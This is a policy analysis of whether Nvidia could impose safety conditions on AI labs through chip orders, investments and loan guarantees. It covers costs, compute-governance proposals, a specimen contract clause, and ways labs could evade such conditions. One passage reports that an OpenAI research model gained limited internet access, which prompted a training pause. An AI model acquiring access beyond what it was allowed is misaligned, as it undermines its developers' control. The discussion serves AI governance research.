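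The table shows how the total changes with the share of chips that Nvidia resells and the amount of the guarantee in force. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Chips resold | No stake or guarantee | Stake only | Stake and half the guarantee | Stake and full guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| None | 7.5 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 12.6 |

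When GPUs are scarce and other buyers are waiting, turning away a lab in which it has no financial interest costs Nvidia about $0.4 billion, less than it earned in an average day of the October quarter. Refusing a lab costs about 14 times as much once the stake and the full guarantee are included.

The assumed 10% fall in the lab's value is pessimistic. OpenAI was worth about $840 billion after its February 2026 round, including the money it raised, so withholding $10 billion of chips would have to erase $84 billion of value. That could happen if investors expected Nvidia to refuse again. If the lab lost only $10 billion of value, Nvidia's stake would lose less than $0.4 billion.

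Nvidia might not have to report such a loss right away. It carries most of its private shares at cost and adjusts their value when there is a new price, such as from a funding round, or when they are impaired. Huang said in August that two of the labs would probably go public soon. Once those labs were public, investors would react to a refusal within minutes.

The guarantee figure is also a maximum. None of the Ohio guarantee is in force yet, so the "stake only" column is closest to Nvidia's position today. The full $105 billion may never be in force at once, because the guarantees on the earliest buildings will be shrinking by the time the last ones open. Nvidia would also pay only what SB Energy could not recover. If the unrecovered amount were 30% of the guarantee, the two-point rise in default risk would cost Nvidia about $0.6 billion.

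How many refused chips Nvidia could resell depends on how far demand exceeds supply. In August, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next year, while supply would allow growth of about 70%. If that demand still holds and supply now allows 75% growth, Nvidia will have about $106 billion of unmet orders in fiscal 2028, so it could easily resell $10 billion of refused chips. Kress reassured investors that Nvidia's systems "can be redeployed to support other customers", which also makes it cheaper for Nvidia to refuse a lab.

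The gross margin matters much less. A fall to 71% or 72%, which Nvidia expects in the January quarter according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), would barely change the result.

### What the calculation omits

The largest omission from this estimate is future orders. At $40 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments are worth roughly $480 billion. If a refusal drove 5% of that to other suppliers and Nvidia could not replace it, Nvidia would lose $24 billion of revenue and about $17 billion of gross profit. That is three times the cost of the original refusal. OpenAI also has an alternative to Nvidia, as an analyst on the August call noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were designing their own chips.

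Refusing a lab might also make other customers, such as cloud companies, worry about their own next orders, even if they had no objection to the safety condition. Nvidia could reduce that worry by publishing the condition in advance and applying it to everyone.

Counting some omitted factors would lower the estimated cost of refusing a customer. If Nvidia sold the chips to Anthropic instead, the value of its Anthropic shares might rise as that of its OpenAI shares fell. A lab that expected to be refused might also accept the condition, and Nvidia would then lose nothing.

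The calculation covers only one lab. If Nvidia refused every lab it supports, it would have to find other buyers for about $185 billion of products in fiscal 2028. Even if all $106 billion of unmet orders came from other customers, $79 billion would remain unsold, and Nvidia would lose about $57 billion of gross profit at a 72% margin. Nvidia can therefore threaten to refuse one lab far more credibly than it can threaten to refuse them all.

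### How a small stake changes a supplier's choices

Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*, showed that when a supplier and its customer each add a markup, the final price can be higher than a combined company would charge. A supplier that owns its customer has a reason to charge it less, because the supplier shares in the customer's profit. A partial stake has the same effect, but it is weaker.

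*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) separates an owner's financial interest from its control. Owning shares in another company can change how an investor runs its own business, even if the investor has no influence over the other company. Nvidia seems to be in roughly this position, since its OpenAI shares give it a reason to supply OpenAI but no evident say over training runs.

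That reason is strongest during a shortage. Suppose OpenAI and a lab in which Nvidia owns nothing both want the same $10 billion of chips. Nvidia earns $7.5 billion whichever lab it supplies. If the chips would add $20 billion to OpenAI's value, Nvidia's stake of about 3.6% would gain roughly $0.7 billion, so Nvidia does better by choosing OpenAI. When chips are plentiful, Nvidia can supply both labs and the stake hardly matters.

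Scarcity therefore lowers the profit that Nvidia would lose by refusing a lab that doesn't meet a safety condition, but it also makes Nvidia's shareholdings more important in deciding which lab to refuse. If Nvidia enforced the condition only when refusing a lab cost it little, the condition would fall hardest on labs in which it had not invested.

### Whether owning many labs encourages caution

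However, Nvidia's stakes in several competing labs arguably give it a reason to want each one to be careful. A serious accident at one lab could lead governments to restrict all of them, or frighten away their customers. An investor in a single lab might accept that risk for the chance that its lab beats the others, but Nvidia would lose on all of its stakes.

The amounts involved make this plausible. Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on 18 November, according to Osmonbekov. An accident that cut this value by 20% would erase $740 billion. A refusal that cost Nvidia $5.5 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an accident by about 0.75 percentage points. For a refusal that cost $0.4 billion, about 0.05 points would be enough.

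Most of this incentive, though, comes from selling chips rather than owning stakes in labs. If an accident halved the value of Nvidia's share portfolio, Nvidia would lose about $49 billion, a small part of the $740 billion. If it had never invested in a lab, it would have nearly as much reason to fear an accident, and refusing to supply a lab would cost it less.

Holding stakes in several labs also protects Nvidia against accidents that hurt only one of them. If customers left OpenAI for Anthropic after a security failure, Nvidia would lose on one stake, gain on the other, and still sell the chips. Its financial interest is therefore in preventing accidents that damage the whole industry.

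Even then, the benefit of a refusal is hard to see. Nvidia would know what sales it had lost, but not whether it had prevented an accident. The refused lab might train the same model on Google's chips, which would leave the risk unchanged. Nvidia would also bear only part of the harm from an accident, so it would tend to spend too little on preventing one.

### A paused run and a canceled order

Nvidia does not need every training run to go ahead, because pausing a run does not cancel a chip order. A lab that pauses usually still owes rent on its GPUs, and it can use them to serve customers or run safety tests. Nvidia loses a sale only if the lab buys fewer chips later.

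OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The whole pause fell within Nvidia's October quarter. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, above its forecast of about $108 billion.

This is weak evidence about demand, because customers had ordered most of those chips long before the pause. Nvidia's later decisions are better evidence. In November it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%, and its supply commitments had grown by $111 billion during the quarter. Nvidia evidently did not expect the pause to reduce its sales much.

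OpenAI's response may even have increased its need for computing, because it now has its strongest models continually test the systems that contain them.

OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days and came during a shortage, so it cannot show what would happen if several labs stopped for a year. Those labs might postpone their next clusters, and lenders might doubt that they could pay for their existing ones. Nvidia would then face lower sales, falling share values and possible payments under its guarantees. But a safety condition that delayed a single run for a few weeks of testing would be much closer to OpenAI's pause, and Nvidia could probably afford it.

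## What a safety condition on chips or funding would have to say

A lawyer drafting a safety condition for Nvidia would have to decide which transaction carries the term, whom it binds, what triggers it, who judges compliance and what happens after a breach. Some of Nvidia's deals could serve as models. Under the 2025 letter with OpenAI, Nvidia would have released money as OpenAI installed hardware, and the Ohio guarantee requires OpenAI to use Nvidia's equipment in return for credit. Researchers have also studied how to govern AI through computing power, though they wrote mostly for governments and cloud companies.

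### What researchers have proposed for cloud companies

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Outsiders can detect a large cluster because it contains thousands of specialized chips and uses a lot of electricity. A chip's owner can stop other people from using it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Companies can count chips and the operations they perform. And a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

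Sastry and colleagues thought these properties could help policymakers see who is developing large models, influence who gets to develop them, and enforce rules. They counted decision-makers at AI companies as policymakers. They also warned that controls on computing could concentrate power and expose trade secrets, and that some dangerous models need little computing. They advised leaving small-scale users alone and imposing controls in advance only where the risk justifies it.

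*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules for cloud companies modeled on those in banking. The US government would require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing, keep records on them and report those who match a high-risk profile. A cloud company can work out how much computing a customer has used from the chip-hours on its bills. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

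*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud companies four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records of what customers use, verifying who customers are and roughly what they are doing, and cutting off those who break the rules. A cloud company can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the work has taken. But without access to the customer's code and data, even a cloud company can't tell whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation, which is what a safety condition would most likely require.

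Nvidia sees less than a cloud company does, because it usually sells the chips and does not run them.

| Role | Cloud company | Nvidia as a chip seller |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards the building and network that hold the model | Can require a security standard before delivery |
| Record keeper | Logs each customer's chip-hours | Knows what it shipped, to whom, and often the intended user |
| Verifier | Can estimate whether a customer is training a large model | Can check the buyer's identity and stated purpose before the sale |
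| Enforcer | Can cut off access at any time | Can withhold the next delivery or payment |

Of the cloud company's roles, checking identity is the easiest for a chip seller to take on, since Nvidia already wants to know the end user when it allocates chips. A chip seller can hardly monitor a customer's work at all. Egan and Heim preferred controls on cloud access because nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use. Nvidia could, however, take on all four roles for customers of its own cloud service, on which Mistral trained a model in 2024.

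### Proposals aimed at chip makers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be running within about a year. One is an end-use declaration, in which the buyer states its line of business and planned workloads and acknowledges the prohibited uses. An auditor then compares the declaration with company registries and accounts. The paper rates this check's effectiveness as low, because a front company can have a plausible business, and rates thorough identity checks as medium. Both checks are meant to catch buyers who lie about who they are, so a frontier lab would pass them easily whether or not it tested its models.

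The proposal for accredited private auditors is more useful to someone drafting a safety condition. The US export control agency has too few resources to check every buyer, so it would license the auditors to do some of the checks. No such system exists yet.

Several recent proposals would use chip sales to enforce safety rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes approving buyers in advance, giving each a quota and penalizing any whose use differs from what they declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would restrict other countries' access to the best chips and would not use those chips for excessively risky training runs themselves. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows chip sales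 only to member states.

These plans leave the decision about what is too risky to governments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes closer to asking chip makers to act first. It describes a 2025 proposal by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that would require a continuing license for the chips used for certain frontier models. It concludes that getting companies such as Nvidia to take part before the law requires it is "the hard part". Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, argued for the simplest version in 2023, saying that the United States should limit the best chips to buyers who accept minimum standards. A sales contract could include that term, but Suleyman expected the government to insist on it.

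### What Nvidia already requires of customers

Nvidia restricts how people use some of its chips after they have bought them. A computer operates a GPU through software called a driver. Under Nvidia's driver license of February 2025, the software for its GeForce and Titan consumer cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". Another GeForce license makes an exception for blockchain processing. Nvidia presumably wants to stop cheap gaming cards from replacing its expensive data center GPUs.

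Putting a safety condition in Nvidia's driver license could be useful because it would not depend on the long chain of sales contracts between Nvidia and a lab. Someone who buys a secondhand card has no sales contract with Nvidia but still has to accept the license to use the driver. The license covers hardware that the user owns or leases, so a lab that installed the driver on rented servers would itself agree to Nvidia's terms. If the cloud company installed the driver, the license would bind that company instead.

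Nvidia's *Software License Agreement* (2026), which covers its business software but not its chips, already contains much of what a safety condition needs. Customers' contracts with their own users must be equally protective, and customers must help investigate breaches. Nvidia or an independent auditor may check a customer's compliance, normally no more than once a year. A customer has 30 days to fix most breaches before Nvidia can end the agreement. Customers also promise not to export Nvidia's products to anyone they have reason to know will use them to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A separate agreement for Nvidia's AI products requires customers to report suspected misuse in writing.

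The agreement requires much less on AI safety. It incorporates Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) terms, in which the company "encourages" customers to take reasonable measures against harm and prohibits only illegal uses. A lab could skip every test for dangerous abilities and still comply, unless a law required the tests.

Nvidia's *Human Rights Policy* (2022) gives the company more discretion. Nvidia checks all customers against US government restrictions and hires outside researchers when it knows too little about a buyer. It acknowledges that it cannot monitor its GPUs in the field, but it reserves the right to decline business that exposes it or anyone else to "unacceptable risk of harm". It also promises to restrict or stop business with a partner linked to human rights abuses until it has high confidence that its products are not involved. Nvidia could cite this policy if it refused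 an unsafe lab, though there is no public sign that it has ever done so.

### Nvidia's safety commitments and public position

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in February 2025, nine months after other companies first signed them at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

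Nvidia's commitment covers the models it builds itself. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) places frontier models in the highest of five risk categories, so Nvidia would have to assess one in detail and get approval from an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee. According to the paper, Nvidia had no frontier models in development. The process does not cover customers' frontier models that run on Nvidia's chips.

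Huang's public statements in 2026 mostly opposed slowing AI development. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That month he also called for AI to be developed "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 October that Huang had pressed Anthropic's chief executive in person about his warnings about AI.

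All of this came before Huang's resignation and return in November. In the September interview, he did accept one limit, that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. A condition requiring a test before release would fit that remark, but one that could stop a training run would be much harder to reconcile with his views.

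### Which transaction should carry the term

Nvidia could impose a safety condition on a lab in which it has no financial interest only through a chip order. During a shortage, refusing to supply such a lab would also cost Nvidia little. But Nvidia loses control of the chips when it delivers them, and it may have no contract with the lab.

When Nvidia buys shares in a lab, it deals with the lab directly and can hold back part of the money until the lab meets a condition, as Amazon did with OpenAI. Nvidia may have few such chances left if, as Huang expected in March, it does not invest in OpenAI or Anthropic again.

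Guarantees last longer, and Nvidia may soon give more of them, for the rest of the Ohio campus and for a second lab. But a guarantee protects a landlord and its lenders, and if Nvidia could withdraw it because a lab failed a test, the lenders would charge more or refuse to lend. So the lab should have to meet the condition before each building's guarantee takes effect, and Nvidia should not be able to withdraw the guarantee after that.

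In a capacity backstop, Nvidia agrees to pay for capacity that a neocloud can't rent out. In return, Nvidia could require the neocloud to put safety terms in every tenant's lease, so one contract might cover several labs. But if the neocloud rejected a tenant over those terms and the capacity stayed empty, Nvidia would have to pay for it.

Guarantees on future buildings look like the best place for Nvidia to attach a safety condition when a large lab needs help with its credit. If a lab needs only chips, Nvidia would have to attach the condition to the chip order.

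### Whom it should bind

A safety condition should cover the lab that signs the contract, its parent, every company the lab controls, and any model they train, whoever owns the chips. If it bound only the lab, it would be easy to evade, because an owner can move chips between companies, as Musk did with Tesla's H100s. If it covered only the cluster Nvidia funded, the lab could train its riskiest model on another.

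If Nvidia has no contract with the lab, it can require the cloud company to pass the condition on, as it does with its software terms. It should also ask for the right to enforce the condition against the lab directly, because the cloud company needs the lab's payments and may be reluctant to enforce it.

Nvidia could instead apply the same condition to every customer above a certain size. That would be fairer to the labs it has invested in, which would otherwise face stricter terms than their competitors. But Nvidia would have to negotiate with many more companies, and each large customer would have a reason to hold out until the others had signed.

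### What should trigger it

A computing threshold is the easiest trigger to check, and a lab knows before it starts whether a training run will cross it. Suppose the limit is 40 million chip-hours. A run on 20,000 GPUs for 90 days takes 43.2 million, which is over the limit. On chips twice as fast, the same run would take 21.6 million and fall below the limit. The contract should therefore set the limit in operations, as Egan and Heim also recommended. It should also count the lab's total use, because if a lab split the run between two cloud companies, each would see only half.

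Computing power is only a rough measure of a model's danger, however. Simkin and colleagues considered a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy a better guide to risk than computing thresholds. Tests measure danger more directly, but a lab can't run them until the model exists. A security standard can apply before the lab switches on its first chip. It makes the model harder to steal but doesn't measure what the model can do.

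These triggers work best together. The threshold can determine which models the condition covers, and the lab can meet the security standard before training. The tests can follow, but they should come before the lab uses the model widely inside the company. A test due only at release would have come too late for the research model that led OpenAI to pause in September 2026.

### Who should judge compliance

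The lab knows its model best and could certify its own compliance cheaply, but it would be deciding whether it should receive the chips or funding. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the outcome, and its stakes in rival labs make it a poor choice to receive detailed test results. A government institute would have more authority than either company, though it might not have the time or permission to work on a private contract.

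That leaves an outside evaluator with direct access to the model. The evaluator would also need a standard, and Nvidia would not have to invent one. Many labs have published safety frameworks, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists their shared features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These include levels of ability that require new precautions, protection of the model against theft, and conditions for halting development. METR (2025) has also put into the public domain a sample framework based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

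A contract that requires a lab to follow its own safety framework is easy to defend, because the lab has already promised to do so. But frameworks vary, and a lab could weaken its own before signing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The contract could require a minimum score on a similar scale, in addition to tests of the model itself.

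### What should happen after a breach

Nvidia could delay its money or chips, cancel them, or demand back what it has already given. A delay is easy to reverse and gives the lab time to fix the problem. Cancellation is a stronger threat but less believable, because it could damage Nvidia's own investment. Demanding money back would be the harshest remedy, and it might leave a lab short of cash just when it needed to spend more on safety.

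The best sequence is probably an automatic delay followed by cancellation after a fixed period. If Nvidia had to decide each time whether to act, the lab would lobby it, and Nvidia would often have a financial reason to give in.

### A specimen clause

This clause applies to a share purchase, because that involves the fewest parties. The amounts and time limits are invented.

> Nvidia will deposit $5 billion with an independent bank when it signs this agreement. The bank will pay the Lab, and the Lab will issue the shares, once the Evaluator certifies that the Lab's next Covered Model has passed. A Covered Model is one that the Lab or a related company trains with more operations than the limit in Schedule 1, on anyone's chips. To pass, the model must meet the Lab's safety framework as published today, the tests in Schedule 2 and the security standard in Schedule 3. The Lab will give the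 Evaluator full access for 45 days before it releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. The Evaluator will treat an unclear result as a failure, and will tell Nvidia and the bank only whether the model passed. After a failure, the Lab may fix the problem and ask for another evaluation. If the model has not passed within 180 days, the bank will return the money to Nvidia. Either company may dispute a result within 10 days, and three experts, chosen in advance, will decide within 30 days whether the Evaluator followed Schedule 2. Until they decide, the bank will keep the money and the 180-day period will pause. If the Lab has not begun to train a Covered Model within 18 months, the bank will pay the Lab at the end of that period. The companies may not change or waive this clause without the Trustee's written agreement.

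Without the 18-month rule, a lab could get the money only by passing a test, which would give it a reason to train a large model quickly. The rule means that a lab that held off would still be paid, unlike OpenAI under the 2025 letter.

When a model fails, Nvidia and the lab may both want the payment to go ahead, and two companies can usually rewrite their contract if both agree. The trustee, perhaps a nonprofit, could block such a change, much as Nvidia can block changes to the Ohio lease.

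### Three labs under the clause

The first lab finishes training in March and gives the model to the evaluator, who finds no serious problem. The bank pays in mid-April. The lab has waited 45 days and used some staff time, but its cluster was free for other work.

The second lab's model gives a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The lab adds safeguards, and the model passes 120 days later. Borrowing $5 billion for those 120 days at 7%, the effective rate on CoreWeave's March 2026 loan, would cost the lab about $115 million in interest, a mild penalty for a company of its size.

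The lab might also release the model without passing. The clause does not forbid this, and the lab would lose less than $5 billion, because it would keep the shares it was going to sell to Nvidia. If it sold them to another investor at a 5% discount, it would lose $250 million, which a successful model could earn back quickly. To prevent the release, the contract would need a separate promise not to release a model that hasn't passed, with a penalty large enough to deter the lab.

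Losing a guarantee could cost a lab more. Suppose Nvidia's backing would lower the interest rate on a landlord's $25 billion of construction debt by two percentage points. Without that backing, the lab would pay about $500 million more in rent every year if the landlord passed on the whole cost.

The third lab fails a cyberattack test and disputes the result, arguing that the evaluator gave the model hacking tools that ordinary users would not have. The experts check only whether Schedule 2 allowed those tools, not whether the model is dangerous. If it did, the failure stands. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the test without them. The lab has little to lose from a dispute, so it might challenge every failure. The contract could discourage this by making the losing side pay the experts.

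A detailed schedule makes disputes easier to settle, but Simkin and colleagues noted that tests go out of date as threats change. Letting the evaluator update the tests will improve them but also give the lab more to dispute.

### Whether Nvidia is fit to set such terms

Critics could reasonably object that Nvidia, a chip designer, has neither the competence nor the mandate to judge whether someone else's model is safe. Nvidia's own framework partly supports this objection. The company had no frontier models in development when Simkin and colleagues wrote the framework, and they acknowledged that few public tests directly measure frontier risks. Nvidia does have some relevant skill, since it supports Garak, a program that checks language models for known weaknesses, and uses it on its own models before release. But testing whether OpenAI's strongest model could help someone build a weapon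 is a different and much harder job.

Nvidia could rely on an outside evaluator for that, just as a bank that finances a ship relies on a surveyor. It would still have to choose the evaluator and agree on the standard, but it could get advice on both. Finding an independent evaluator would be harder. A lab that dislikes one evaluator's results may insist on another next time, so the companies should choose the evaluator and pay its fee before anyone knows the result. The evaluator must also confirm that it is testing the model the lab will use. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that men linked to Supermicro set up fake servers with copied serial labels to fool inspectors, and it would be easier for a lab to submit a safer version of its model.

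An evaluator can't give Nvidia a mandate to set safety conditions. Heim and colleagues point out that banks and airlines check their customers because the law requires it, and no law requires Nvidia to check its customers' models. Nvidia hardly needs a mandate to put conditions on its own money, since investors do this all the time and a lab that dislikes the conditions can look for another investor. The objection that Nvidia lacks a mandate is stronger for chips during a shortage, when a lab may have nowhere else to get a large cluster and Nvidia's terms would work much like a regulation that no government had approved.

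## How far a condition on Nvidia's chips would reach

A lab that rejected Nvidia's safety condition would still have the GPUs it already uses. It could also switch to another company's chips, or rent Nvidia's from a cloud company with spare capacity. Nvidia would have trouble noticing some of these moves, and even more trouble stopping them.

### Training on chips already delivered

Nvidia has no practical way to recall a chip after delivery, so refusing to supply a lab, for example by withholding its next order for six months, affects only the chips the lab has yet to receive.

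The lab in this example has slightly more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated operations per second. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million, with a likely range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and estimates that about half went to research and training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling about every six months.

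Suppose the lab has 2 million H100-equivalents, split evenly between research and customers, and has ordered 2 million more for January. Installation takes three months, so the lab plans to start using them in April. Nvidia holds the order until July, so the lab can't start using the chips until October.

Nothing changes before April, because the lab would have been using its old fleet anyway. From April to September it has half the computing power it planned on, but it can still train a very large model. Suppose its last big model took 200,000 H100s for 90 days and the next needs four times as much computing, roughly a year's growth for frontier training runs. Training would take 72 days if the lab used all 1 million of its research chips. That is the best case, since the chips are probably spread over several sites and all other research would have to stop. A model needing four times as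 much computing again would take 288 days on the old fleet, against 144 on the planned one. The missing order would hardly delay the next model, but a longer refusal could badly delay the one after it.

Customers would feel the shortage sooner. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If use of the lab's models grew that fast from January, customers would need 1.47 million H100-equivalents by the end of March and 2.16 million by the end of June, which is more than its whole fleet. The lab would have to turn customers away or take chips from research. Some labs have more slack than this one. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing,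 2026).

A six-month refusal would therefore cost the lab sales without stopping it from training the model that worried Nvidia.

Nvidia also can't take back chips that cloud companies have received but not yet switched on. Epoch AI estimated that chip companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay before chips are switched on. The other 4 million were more than twice OpenAI's fleet.

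Nvidia could not tell from its order book that a lab was training on its old chips. The cloud company would see the job in its usage records, but it might have no duty to tell Nvidia. Outsiders might notice the lab rationing its customers. Anthropic raised Claude's usage limits when it announced a deal for more computing with SpaceX. A lab that was short of chips might therefore lower its limits, though it could have other reasons to do so.

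### Switching to other companies' chips

Several frontier models already depend largely on chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Google DeepMind primarily uses Google's TPUs. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia GPUs. In a separate announcement that month, it said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

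Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much frontier computing lay outside Nvidia's reach at the end of 2025. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Total | On other companies' chips | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | About 0 | Almost entirely Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.2 | Same mix as Google's whole fleet, three-quarters TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.9 | Trainium supplies 0.5; half of the rest is TPUs |
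| Meta's AI lab | 1.0 | 0.2 | Same mix as Meta's whole fleet, one-fifth AMD |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 | Entirely Nvidia |
| All five | 6.2 | 2.3 | |

On these assumptions, a condition on Nvidia's chips could not have covered about 37% of the five labs' computing. The share falls to 31% if Anthropic used no TPUs, and rises to 48% if Anthropic and DeepMind used no Nvidia chips. The estimate also compares chips by advertised speed, which can differ from how fast they train a model.

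The share has probably risen since. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That was double the previous quarter's shipments and more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

Many of those chips are for Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September that Broadcom planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 gigawatts in 2027, with perhaps another 10 in 2028. Some forecasters expected Anthropic's entire fleet to draw only 5 or 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Anthropic also has an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, and in July it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026).

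Anthropic's contracts would be hard to cancel. Sean reported that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110.0 billion with Amazon over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its minimum for Microsoft, where it agreed to use Nvidia systems, is $44.9 billion. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chip fleet to peak in 2027 and Broadcom's to exceed 70% by the end of the decade.

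OpenAI is further behind. In October 2025 it agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as the deployment proceeds. Oracle, one of OpenAI's main cloud providers, planned to begin with 50,000 of AMD's new MI450 chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

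OpenAI has also designed a chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's custom chips in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said that Jalapeno runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. Tan was promoting a product, and his comparison covers running finished models, not training them. Jalapeno could still help OpenAI get around a refusal, because moving customers to it would free Nvidia GPUs for training.

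However, a lab that Nvidia refused could not quickly switch to other chips. Tan said in September that demand for Broadcom's AI chips exceeded what it could supply in 2027. Google and Amazon build AI models themselves, and Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own computing needs first. The lab would also need time to adapt its software. Morningstar thinks the cost of leaving Cuda, Nvidia's programming platform, makes it unlikely that another chip designer will lead in AI training. Anthropic has software that assigns each job to whichever chip suits it, but building it took "years of significant investment", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

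AI companies also sign contracts for computing capacity before the data centers are working. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* concluded that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller labs because it uses so many providers, but distinguished its contracted capacity from the capacity that has power and permits.

A condition on Nvidia's chips would fall hardest on xAI and Mistral, which depend on them, and would barely affect Google DeepMind. Anthropic could probably manage without new Nvidia chips by 2028, though it would be worse off. OpenAI is in between, and being refused chips would give it a strong reason to speed up its plans to use alternatives.

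Nvidia could easily see a large lab switch to other chips, but it could not do much about it. Broadcom tells investors how many gigawatts it expects to deliver to each lab, and Anthropic had to describe its main contracts in order to sell shares to the public. Nvidia would also see the lab's own purchase forecasts shrink.

### Renting Nvidia's chips from someone else

A lab that Nvidia refused to supply might still be able to rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Except for Google, they mostly bought Nvidia chips, and all of them but Meta were already large cloud companies.

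Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the best example of how this could work. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Musk's xAI had built to train its own models, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported a price of up to $15 billion a year. By October, according to Forlini, further deals had brought the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, all for computing on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns.

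Nvidia had sold those GPUs for one lab to use, but a competing lab ended up with them. Nothing public suggests that the companies needed Nvidia's consent. If Nvidia had been refusing to supply Anthropic at the time, the deal would have undone much of the refusal's effect.

Renting would be harder for the lab in the earlier example. To replace its missing 2 million H100-equivalents, it would need an eighth of all the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, and other customers had long contracts for many of them. A data center the size of Colossus 1 would replace only 15% of the loss. But that would be plenty for one training run, and could be enough for a lab that cared most about its next model.

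Nvidia could close this gap only by requiring cloud companies to apply the condition to their own customers. A narrow version would forbid a cloud company from renting the new chips to a lab that had rejected the terms. The cloud company could then give the new chips to other customers and move the lab onto its old ones. A broader version would cover every Nvidia chip the company owns. Renting the lab even an old H100 would then put the company's next delivery at risk. The broader version is Nvidia's only contractual way to reach chips it has already sold. It would work better on a neocloud such as CoreWeave than on Amazon or Google.

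Even the broad version should probably apply only to new rentals and renewals. A cloud company that cut off a paying customer in the middle of a five-year contract would owe damages, and it would reasonably ask Nvidia to pay them.

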